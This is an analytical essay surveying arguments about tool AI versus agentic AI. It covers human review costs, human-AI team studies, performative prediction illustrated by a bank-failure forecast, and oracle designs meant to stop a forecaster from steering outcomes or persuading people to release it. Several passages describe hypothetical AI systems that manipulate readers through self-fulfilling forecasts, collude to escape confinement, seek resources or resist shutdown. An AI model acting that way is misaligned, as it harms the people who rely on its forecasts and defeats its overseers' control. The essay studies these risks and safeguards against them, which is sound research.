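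It also doesn't change the finished plan, which can include self-defence even if the program that found it has no self. Rob Bensinger argues this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He thinks the danger lies in sequences of actions that push the world towards a state that is very hard to reach, and that talk of agents and self-awareness obscures this. His example is a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger expects that executing a plan chosen at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would succeed would very probably kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes anybody who could get in the way.

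This applies Omohundro's argument to plans instead of machines, so it no longer depends on the machine's goals. But the conclusion depends heavily on drawing the plan at random. A user of Karnofsky's tool could require the plan to stay within a budget and leave everyone alive, and could read it before acting. Bensinger expects such precautions to be inadequate because he thinks current training methods yield systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of very clever people. He bases this on general reasoning about how the methods work and does not measure the plans that systems produce. His argument is best read as a warning about carrying out ambitious plans that nobody has understood.

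In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less dramatic way for a tool to lead to an agent. He imagined an owner asking a tool for the best realistic plan that uses the owner's money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of the owner's resources, and if it's more capable than the owner's staff, the best plan will probably put it in charge. Armstrong called this a somewhat weak argument, and the owner can always refuse. But the tool wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because its advice might well be correct.

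### What a human reviewer costs

Gwern's economic argument starts from that possibility. People want results, such as photographs found or money made, he wrote, and they value predictions only as a means to those results. A machine that does the job is therefore worth more to them than one that only advises them, unless the machine that acts is considerably worse at the job. A tool also keeps a person involved in every decision, and the better the machine gets, the more that person holds it back.

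Gwern used Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If human work takes a fraction *h* of the total time and the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a decision takes an hour of computing and an hour of human review. If the computing becomes ten times faster, the decision takes 66 minutes instead of 120, which is about 1.8 times as fast. With a machine a hundred times faster, the process is 1.98 times as fast, and with an infinitely fast one it is twice as fast. A competitor who drops the review and uses the hundredfold machine decides in 36 seconds, 200 times as fast as the original process. By the same formula, removing a step that takes a tenth of the time raises speed by at most 11 per cent (he gives 10).

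Gwern's example was high-frequency trading, where a fraction of a second decides who gets the profit, so no profitable firm could have many people checking individual trades. He thought the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up huge losses in 2012, was unsurprising, because at that speed the losses mounted before people could find the fault and intervene. A shortage of people can also weaken human oversight. Gwern reported that the US Air Force had great difficulty recruiting and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that those it had were turning into rubber stamps.

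Under Amdahl's law, human review causes a much smaller slowdown when the rest of the work is slow. If a new drug needs ten years of laboratory work and trials, a week spent reading the machine's proposal adds about 0.2 per cent to the total time. Several reviewers working in parallel can also raise the number of decisions made per day, even though each decision still takes as long. Grace similarly argued that the slowdown depends on how often people have to intervene. Checking in once a day might slow a machine very little, but a machine that needed a person to understand and approve every use of its internal resources could be extremely slow. She added that even a small disadvantage might make a well-supervised machine uncompetitive, especially if the supervision mostly guards against rare disasters.

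Companies have already replaced systems that predict with systems that act to produce an effect. YouTube once chose videos by predicting what a user would watch next, and later used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the project's lead author saying in 2019 that it gave YouTube its largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The agent-like system succeeded commercially over the tool-like one. Critics of oracles had been worrying about this same ability to lead users.

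Gwern even doubted that Google Maps was a proper tool. He assumed that Google constantly tests versions of it on users and keeps those that increase use, while drivers who follow its directions send back data about traffic they helped create. He called it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. The route search inside such a system can still have no goals, even if Google uses testing to select the displays and defaults around it for their effect on people.

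### From chess teams to generative AI

The delay is justified if people improve the decisions. Gwern used the history of chess to consider how long that might last. In "advanced chess", human players compete with help from computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to programs but won by choosing well among the suggested moves. Around 2007, Gwern says, players increasingly lost because of mistakes the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse. Eventually, people's main remaining role was to prepare openings before the game.

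Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so players soon find out when their own judgement has become a handicap. Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

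The result depended on which partner was stronger. In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so adding people made the AI's results worse. With pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the team 90. Across all the experiments, teams did better than their stronger member when that was the human (*g* = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is how tool AI is supposed to work.

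Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers collected by October 2026. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

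Some teams of people and AI outperform both members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored 0.534 on average over three problems. Two simpler arrangements left out either the person or the language model, and the better of them scored 0.484, so the full teams did about 10 per cent better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. People who could converse with GPT-4o did better than either, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself.

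Conversation seems to have mattered. Riedl and Weidmann also examined data from 1,621 people who received an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. These people gained only where the AI was right, and on every item where it was wrong they did worse than people working alone. This counts against a tool that gives a recommendation and relies on a person to catch its mistakes. GPT-4o was also weak by the standards of late 2026, so its success in partnership is weak evidence about teams with a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. The results where the AI was already stronger than the person are more relevant to such teams, and they mostly favour leaving the person out.

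But they favour it on average performance, and a reviewer may be there to prevent a rare catastrophe. Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions a machine makes ten small errors, which cost £1,000 each, and one large error, which costs £10 million. A reviewer who adds 30 small errors but stops the large one half the time makes the team much less accurate, yet reduces the expected loss from £10.01 million to £5.04 million. The results on one-way advice make it doubtful that people would catch the large error that often, and their success probably depends on whether they have some independent way to check the answer.

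### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considered his second argument more important. He thought agents would give better advice even if customers were content with advice alone, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns faster than one that has to take what it is given.

The textbook case is a search for a threshold. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a seal fails, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Each test shows only whether the seal fails at one temperature. Tests at random temperatures are mostly wasted because they fall far from the threshold, and it takes about 1,000 of them before neighbouring tests are typically 0.001 apart. An engineer who chooses the temperatures can start at 0.5. If the seal holds, the threshold must be higher, so the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests it is 1/1,024,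 just under 0.001.

For a margin of error ε, random testing needs a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, while halving needs about log₂(1/ε). If the margin is one in a million, that is roughly a million tests against 20. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses the same example, then shows how easily this advantage disappears. Suppose the seal fails only inside one narrow band of width 0.001. A test outside the band rules out nearby temperatures but doesn't show whether the band is higher or lower, so the engineer may need on the order of 1,000 tests, however well they are chosen.

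Real problems fall between these cases, usually far from the best one. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error* (2018) lists earlier results for one method of choosing data. Depending on the dataset, the method did worse than random selection, matched it, or cut the data needed by a factor of two or three. A threefold reduction is valuable when each label requires a laboratory experiment, but it doesn't give agents an overwhelming advantage.

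Choosing data doesn't require a will either. The halving rule works without preferring any location for the threshold or using the answer for anything. Karnofsky's tool could display "test at 0.75 next" and wait, and a person could easily handle ten such requests. If a system needed millions of experiments, waiting for people would again limit its overall speed, as Amdahl's law describes. Later designers proposed having ordinary program code around a predictor gather the data. Safety depends on whether the system chooses experiments only for the information they would provide or also for their effects on the world.

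Gwern describes all his other examples as actions, though they range from the inside of a network to the outside world. Attention lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and adaptive computation lets it spend longer on hard cases. Other programs choose the order of the training data, the speed of learning or the design of the network itself. These methods improve performance. But a translation program that attends more to one word than another isn't an agent in the sense that worries Omohundro and Bostrom, because its choices aren't aimed at changing anything beyond its own calculation. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore shows that good tools contain many internal choices, which supporters of tool AI can accept.

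His better evidence comes from systems that learn by trying things. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict moves from records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Fixed data is a bigger problem for a robot arm, because a collection of random movements might not include a single successful grip to learn from. The arm has to try the best movement it has found so far and use the result to improve.

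A fixed collection of data also has gaps, which can make even a system without goals dangerous through ordinary mistakes. Gwern mentions that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain poor strategies, because people avoid those strategies and so the records contain no examples of them. An agent that explores will reach such positions by mistake during training and learn to handle them. For a tool that advises on power grids or medicines, the equivalent gap would be an emergency that people had always managed to prevent.

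AlphaGo, however, explored on a simulated board, where the rules were exact and losing a game did no harm. Learning by trial can achieve just as much in other fields that have a good simulator or a reliable way to check answers, and after 2024 developers relied on it heavily in mathematics and programming. No such simulator exists for a national economy. An agent could learn about an economy by experimenting on it, but its mistakes would harm the people living there.

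### Gwern's proof that agents include tools

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can behave like a tool by choosing only to communicate, but it can also act when that would give a better result. Let *T* be everything a tool could do, *A* everything an agent could do, and V a measure of how well each course of behaviour turns out. Since *A* contains all of *T*, the highest value of V in *A* is at least as high as the highest value in *T*.

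That much is correct, but it compares only the best that each could do. By the same reasoning, the lowest value of V in *A* is at least as low as the lowest in *T*, because a larger set of options can also include worse ones. Where a real system falls between these limits depends on its training. Gwern acknowledges part of this when he says that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its losses. An agent that orders 200 useless experiments before learning to leave a problem alone has done worse than a tool that could never order any. If one of those experiments releases a pathogen, there may be no time afterward to make up the loss.

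The proof also treats two machines as equivalent if they produce the same output. But an agent that only prints answers still has its goal, so its answers may match a tool's only as long as accuracy serves that goal.

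## 2017 to 2024: questions whose answers change what they predict

Accuracy is a less harmless goal for a forecasting machine than it appears. When people read a forecast and act on it, the forecast helps to cause what happens next, so the machine can raise its score by changing the world instead of understanding it better. The technical literature calls such self-affecting predictions "performative".

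Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one correct prediction exists, provided the outcome doesn't jump when the announcement changes slightly, but they did not need to consider whether a machine rewarded for accuracy would make that prediction.

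### A bank that might fail

Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted machine announces a failure probability p, depositors withdraw money, and the chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. Announcing 50 per cent would therefore raise the chance to 55 per cent. The only forecast that is still correct after people have read it is 2/3, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.7p.

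Suppose the developers score the machine by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. If the real chance of failure after the announcement is q, the expected error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how badly the forecast misstates the chance. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest at even odds. A forecaster normally has no influence on q, so it does best by reporting p = q, but in this example the machine's announcement changes q.

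| Announced chance | Real chance afterwards | Misstatement | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 34% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 67% | 67% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Announcing certain failure gives less than half the expected error of the honest forecast, so a machine that picks the announcement with the lowest expected error will announce 100 per cent. That overstates the chance of failure and ruins a bank that would probably have survived. The machine picks it because a bank in a panic is easier to predict, and it doesn't need to have harm as a goal. Switching to the logarithmic score used for language models doesn't fix this, because the best-scoring announcement is then about 96 per cent, when the real chance is about 87.

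Rubi and Johannes describe an extreme version of this worry in the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Life is chaotic, they point out, so the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or under a hostile machine's control. A forecaster would need enormous influence to bring about such a world, but the bank example shows that a forecaster with much less influence can still have a bad incentive.

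### Influencing people without trying to

The calculation assumes a machine that compares possible announcements by their effects, and ordinary training may not produce one. Suppose developers publish a forecast for many similar banks, see how many fail, change the forecast to that failure rate and publish again. If they start at 20 per cent, they will publish 34, then 44, then 51, and so on towards 67, the honest forecast. They never reach 100 because each correction takes the last set of outcomes as given. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Publishing the forecast still more than triples the bank's risk, but the machine hasn't chosen it for that effect.

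*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) includes an experiment in which 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two over several rounds, while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because people changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed fairly stable. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy might have concluded that the AI was learning.

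*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a trained predictor could still come to steer people. First, the model might search among candidate forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Second, developers or markets might keep whichever models score best, which would favour steering even if nobody trained for it. For example, if regulators hired the firm with the best record on bank failures, a firm whose model started panics could win the contract. Third, a model trained only on historical data might start to steer once it could influence outcomes. Fourth, future developers might use training methods that don't work by gradual correction.

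It is hard to rule out that a model would exploit its influence on outcomes by testing it on more historical data. As Rubi and Johannes observe, such data contain no cases where the model's own forecast affected the outcome. A model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can therefore fit the data equally well.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would be safe even if the machine wanted to steer events. They were deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the confined oracle Armstrong had studied in 2012 could be arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it.

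In Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, a random event determines whether people read each answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before reading its answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. The oracle can't raise its reward by persuading readers, because it earns nothing for the answers they read.

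If erasure happens once in 100 questions, the oracle's expected penalty for its bank forecast is 0.01 × [(p − 0.2)² + 0.16]. This is smallest at p = 0.2, so the oracle reports 20 per cent, which is the correct chance if depositors never see the forecast. It gains nothing from a panic in the other 99 cases. But once depositors read the forecast, the chance rises to 34 per cent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, then 6 is the correct answer when nobody reads it, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would still be correct after publication is 10.5.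 As training went on, the network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones.

Heitzig objects that anyone reading an answer based on the assumption that nobody will read it knows the assumption is false. This is a serious problem for a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money, but less of one for people who want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted. A town that asks how many people a flood would kill wants to know how many would die if it ignored the answer, so that it can build a wall. The same assumption is also the right one for predicting what a research team would write after a year's work without the oracle's help.

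Erasures also slow learning, because the oracle learns only from erased questions, which in this example means one lesson per 100 questions. Someone also has to make sure that the erased question gets a proper answer in the real world. An oracle can't usefully predict whether a treatment works unless, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment without its advice. People also can't get around an erasure by asking another oracle, because the original oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the other oracle's answer.

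Rubi and Johannes expect people to do this anyway, and they show that several oracles can undo the protection even if each works as designed. Suppose two companies ask their own counterfactual oracles about the bank, and depositors read both answers. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's. Each therefore reports 0.2 plus 0.7 times the other's answer, and the only consistent result is that both report 2/3. This is the self-affecting forecast that the design was meant to avoid. If the bank had several self-consistent forecasts, it would be hard to predict which one the oracles would settle on.

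*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests erasing answers only in the model that the machine uses for planning, so that people never lose a real answer. The machine's score then depends on what a model predicts would happen if nobody read the answer, instead of on what actually happened when nobody read it, and the prediction could be wrong.

The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the original design in machine learning terms. The design's main strength is that, after the oracle has answered, the system decides at random which answers to score, so an oracle that can't predict the choice can't behave well only on those answers. But the post warns that a hostile group or another AI might take control of the scoring before the outcome is known, and an oracle that expects this might give answers that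 suit the new owner. It also warns that training might produce a machine that pursues something other than its score.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle design restricts what the machine can write rather than changing its incentives. People list answers they believe are all safe, and the oracle has to choose one. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade anyone to release a machine.

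This protects against dangerous messages but not against self-fulfilling ones. Suppose the bank's list contains only "will fail" and "will survive", depositors treat these as a 100 and a 0 per cent chance of failure, and the oracle gets a point for being right. It would be right 80 per cent of the time if it said "will survive" and 90 per cent if it said "will fail", so it predicts failure and causes it. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered such questions the worst to ask an oracle of this design, because it can make an unlikely answer likely by giving it. They recommended questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies.

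A short list also carries little information. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a case where people trust messages of up to five bits, enough for a choice among 32 answers. The gene for a small protein of 100 amino acids has 300 letters, each with four possibilities, so it takes 600 bits, or 120 such answers. People can't safely collect them all and check the gene only at the end, because two oracles that each supply half of an answer could instead supply two halves of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it led to their release. To prevent this, people have to check and reward each part before asking for the next, but they can't judge five bits of a gene in isolation. A single oracle could do the same if its reward depended on several questions together, so its reward has to depend only on the current question.

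The design works better for choosing among projects. A funder could list 32 research proposals, fund the one the oracle names and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder can judge the results by any standard, even an unwritten one. But the oracle's reward then depends on the funder's later opinion, so the arrangement is safe only if a single name from the list is too little information to manipulate that opinion.

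### What a better scoring rule can achieve

An alternative is to publish every forecast and look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues studied strictly proper scoring rules, which give honest forecasts the highest expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. They proved that for every such rule there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast where a different forecast has a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

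The bank example shows how a small misstatement can reduce the forecaster's expected error. If the forecaster raises its announcement from 66.7 to 70 per cent, the real chance rises to 69 per cent. Because the misstatement is small, it adds only 0.0001 to the expected error, while the change in the real chance makes the outcome easier to predict. The total therefore falls from 0.222 to 0.214.

With two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the gap between the forecast and the real chance as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. Their rules increase the penalty for error exponentially as the forecast rises. For the bank, such a rule could limit the gap to one percentage point, with a forecast of 70 per cent and a real chance of 69. But it would then penalise a small error near 2/3 more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2,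 so a model trained this way might hardly learn to forecast even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule this accurate has similarly uneven penalties.

With three or more outcomes, such as failure, survival and a takeover, no proper scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small in every situation where the forecast has a given degree of influence. In the paper's 948 simulations, which used five outcomes and a squared-error score, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives about the same distance.

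Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, avoid this problem by scoring only the gap between the forecast and the real chance q. In the bank example, the forecaster would receive a penalty of 0.01 for announcing 100 per cent and none for announcing 2/3, and would gain nothing from making failure easier to predict. Nobody observes q, so theScorer has to estimate the penalty. If 100 similar banks receive the same forecast f and a share r of them fails, the estimate is (r − f)² − r(1 − r)/99, which is right on average. It requires at least two outcomes, so the method suits forecasts of loan defaults much better than a forecast of a single financial crisis.

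A machine that gives only honest forecasts can still face a dangerous choice about which one to publish. Oesterheld and colleagues describe three self-consistent forecasts for a bank, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Each is true once published, so scoring for honesty can't distinguish between them, but the choice largely determines whether the bank survives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats published forecasts as interventions and leaves any such choice to audited code outside the predictor.

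### Advice about what to do

People often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. If a forecast affects the outcome only through what people do, a forecast of the form "if you do this, that will happen" should not change the outcome it predicts for that action. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose.

Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm whose numbers can also be applied to the bank. Suppose an emergency loan would save the bank half the time, and new managers would save it a quarter of the time. The regulator chooses whichever option has the better forecast and scores the forecaster on that option alone. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator makes the loan, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives the loan a 20 per cent chance, the regulator replaces the managers instead, so the loan forecast is never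 tested and the expected error falls to about 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scores can't prevent this in general. One remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the regulator, with a small bonus for accuracy. This can work when the regulator picks the action with the best forecast and the best option is clearly ahead of the others. But someone then has to write down what counts as a good result, and the forecaster has a goal about the world, which gives up most of what made tool AI attractive.

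Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. A choice that makes the outcome easier to predict helps all of them equally, so the benefit cancels out. The regulator believes the more hopeful forecast for each option. Suppose one forecaster lies about the loan and the other is honest. The regulator makes the loan, and the liar has an expected error of 0.34 to the honest forecaster's 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both lie, they tie, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proved that under this arrangement the regulator chooses the best option and gets honest forecasts about it, and that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this unless it makes the forecasters compete in the same way.

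Hudson also trained neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding them for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the networks became less accurate about the actions overall, and the simulated user stopped benefiting from further training. Competition kept both accuracy and the user's results improving, and it removed most of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

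The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If only one of them understood the loan, the other couldn't expose a false forecast about it. Hudson's experiments included forecasters that disagreed somewhat, and the method still worked, but that is weak evidence about a superintelligent forecaster whose rivals know much less. The arrangement also assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. Two machines that would both gain from an escape, like the oracles in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, would have a reason to cooperate.

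### Reporting a range

Heitzig thinks a forecast's influence is not a problem, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn, but that it is dangerous to let the machine choose among several answers that would all come true. Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a range set by a fixed rule. For the bank, the rule starts with 20 per cent, the chance if nobody reads the forecast, and repeatedly works out what the chance would be if people read the latest figure, giving 34, 44, 51 and so on. The range runs from the starting figure to the limit of this sequence, so the oracle reports "between 20 and 67 per cent". If depositors settle on any number in that range and act on it, the real chance also falls within the range.

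This result assumes that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than every number in it would on its own, which might not be true of people who find uncertainty alarming. The range can also leave out important possibilities. Heitzig gives the example of a start-up company with self-consistent chances of success at 10, 80 and 90 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance if nobody reads a forecast. Starting from 40, the procedure moves down towards 10 and never reaches 80 or 90. Another version of the rule includes all three, but its answer, "between 10 and 90 per cent", would help few investors. Both versions also need estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody has made, and Heitzig leaves open how to get them.

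### Questions that an answer can't change

All these difficulties depend on the answer changing the outcome. If the bank's chance of failure stayed at 20 per cent whatever the machine announced, a forecast of 20 per cent would score best under squared error, the counterfactual oracle would give the same answer, and Heitzig's range would contain only that number. The difficulties are also small when the answer has little influence. With two outcomes and a squared-error score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the error in the best-scoring forecast to half the influence. If the most alarming forecast could raise the bank's risk by only two percentage points compared with the most reassuring one, the best-scoring forecast would be wrong by at most one point.

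Predictions have no influence on the answers to questions in pure mathematics. Announcing that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime can't make it prime, and a forecast can't change the date of the next eclipse either. The wording of the question matters, though, because a forecast that someone will prove a certain conjecture within a year could attract mathematicians to the problem and so help make itself true. Even when the answer is fixed, a system can be rewarded for manipulation if its score depends on whether a human reader finds its argument convincing. A computer program that checks every step of a formal proof avoids this, because it can score the proof before anyone reads it.

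## 2018 to 2019: whether intelligence brings goals with it

People can remove much of the reward for manipulation by choosing questions carefully and scoring answers before anyone reads them. These precautions would offer less protection if any machine clever enough to answer very hard questions also had its own goals. Many researchers expected such a machine to have them, partly because of a theorem about consistent choices.

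### Trading in a circle

Suppose a trading program owns a crate of coffee. It will pay a penny to swap coffee for tea, a penny to swap tea for cocoa, and a penny to swap cocoa for coffee. After three swaps it has the coffee back and has lost three pence. A dealer who repeats the cycle 10,000 times makes £300. Economists call this a money pump, and it works because the program's preferences are circular. A program that ranked cocoa above tea and tea above coffee would pay two pence and then keep the cocoa.

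In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistent preferences look like when outcomes are uncertain. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states their theorem for preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. The theorem has four conditions. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it had a utility function and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's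 probability times its utility.

The program's utilities come from its choices between gambles. We can set the utility of coffee at 0 and the utility of cocoa at 1. If the program is indifferent between tea and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of cocoa and a 40 per cent chance of coffee, then tea has a utility of 0.6. The program will therefore keep its tea rather than accept a fair coin toss between cocoa and coffee, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

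In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the usual argument from this theorem to danger, which he rejects. The argument is that a sufficiently advanced machine would not throw away things it values, so it would have no preferences that a dealer could exploit. It would therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility, and such a machine would probably seek resources and resist shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot does. If the argument is right, tool AI works only while the tool is fairly weak.

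### A utility function for every behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step because one can fit a utility function to any behaviour, as Karnofsky had remarked in passing about Google Maps. For any machine, one can define U(h, a) as 1 if the machine takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, and the machine maximises this function perfectly. A robot that twitches at random maximises such a function too, but nobody would expect it to resist being switched off. Even the program that trades in a circle maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks a history of circular trades above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

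*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The robot and a chess engine differ in the length of the function that describes them. "Win the game" is three words long and helps predict the engine's moves in positions no one has seen before. The robot's function has to list every twitch, so it can't predict the robot's next move. The theorem doesn't establish whether a short function about the outside world predicts what a machine will do in new situations, which depends on the machine.

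Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that there can be pressure toward goal-directed behavior even if coherence arguments don't logically imply it. A machine that already has some goals can often achieve more of them by removing its inconsistencies. Levine adds that competition may eliminate agents that others can exploit, and that reinforcement learning builds an objective into training. He also warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal.

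These are good reasons to expect coherent behaviour from a system that developers train to get results. They are weaker reasons to expect it from a pure predictor, which may have no preferences about the world to make consistent. They also don't show which preferences a system would end up with, since the trading program could escape the money pump by dropping any one of its three.

### A machine that can't compare everything

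Thornley disputed an earlier step, the claim that a capable machine would meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Losses and exploitation don't appear in the theorem, so this claim requires a further argument. He thought the argument for one of the conditions, completeness, failed.

Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness because the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

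A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The owner of the egg and a dollar could swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though neither swap went against their preferences. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down prevents this. An owner who follows it and has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley showed that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent avoids exploitation without being an expected-utility maximiser. In principle, a machine could have the same kind of gap between shutting down today and shutting down tomorrow, so that a small benefit from another day would give it no reason to resist being shut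 down today.

A critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* called its title straightforwardly wrong and wanted stronger reasons for giving up completeness. Others thought that a theorem could count as a coherence theorem without mentioning losses, if its conditions describe ways of not harming one's own interests. Thornley's rule also makes an agent's preferences look more complete over time, though the agent doesn't need complete preferences from the start. Once the owner has given up the egg and the dollar, for example, they will always keep the album over the egg, just as if they preferred it.

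Some theorems do connect inconsistency with losses directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses one by Bruno de Finetti that concerns beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance, and will pay 60p for a ticket on either outcome that wins £1 if the forecast is right. It will buy both tickets for £1.20 and collect £1, losing 20p whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that a forecaster can avoid every such sure loss if and only if its figures obey the laws of probability. This suits tool AI, because a forecaster can have consistent beliefs about rain without preferring rain or sunshine.

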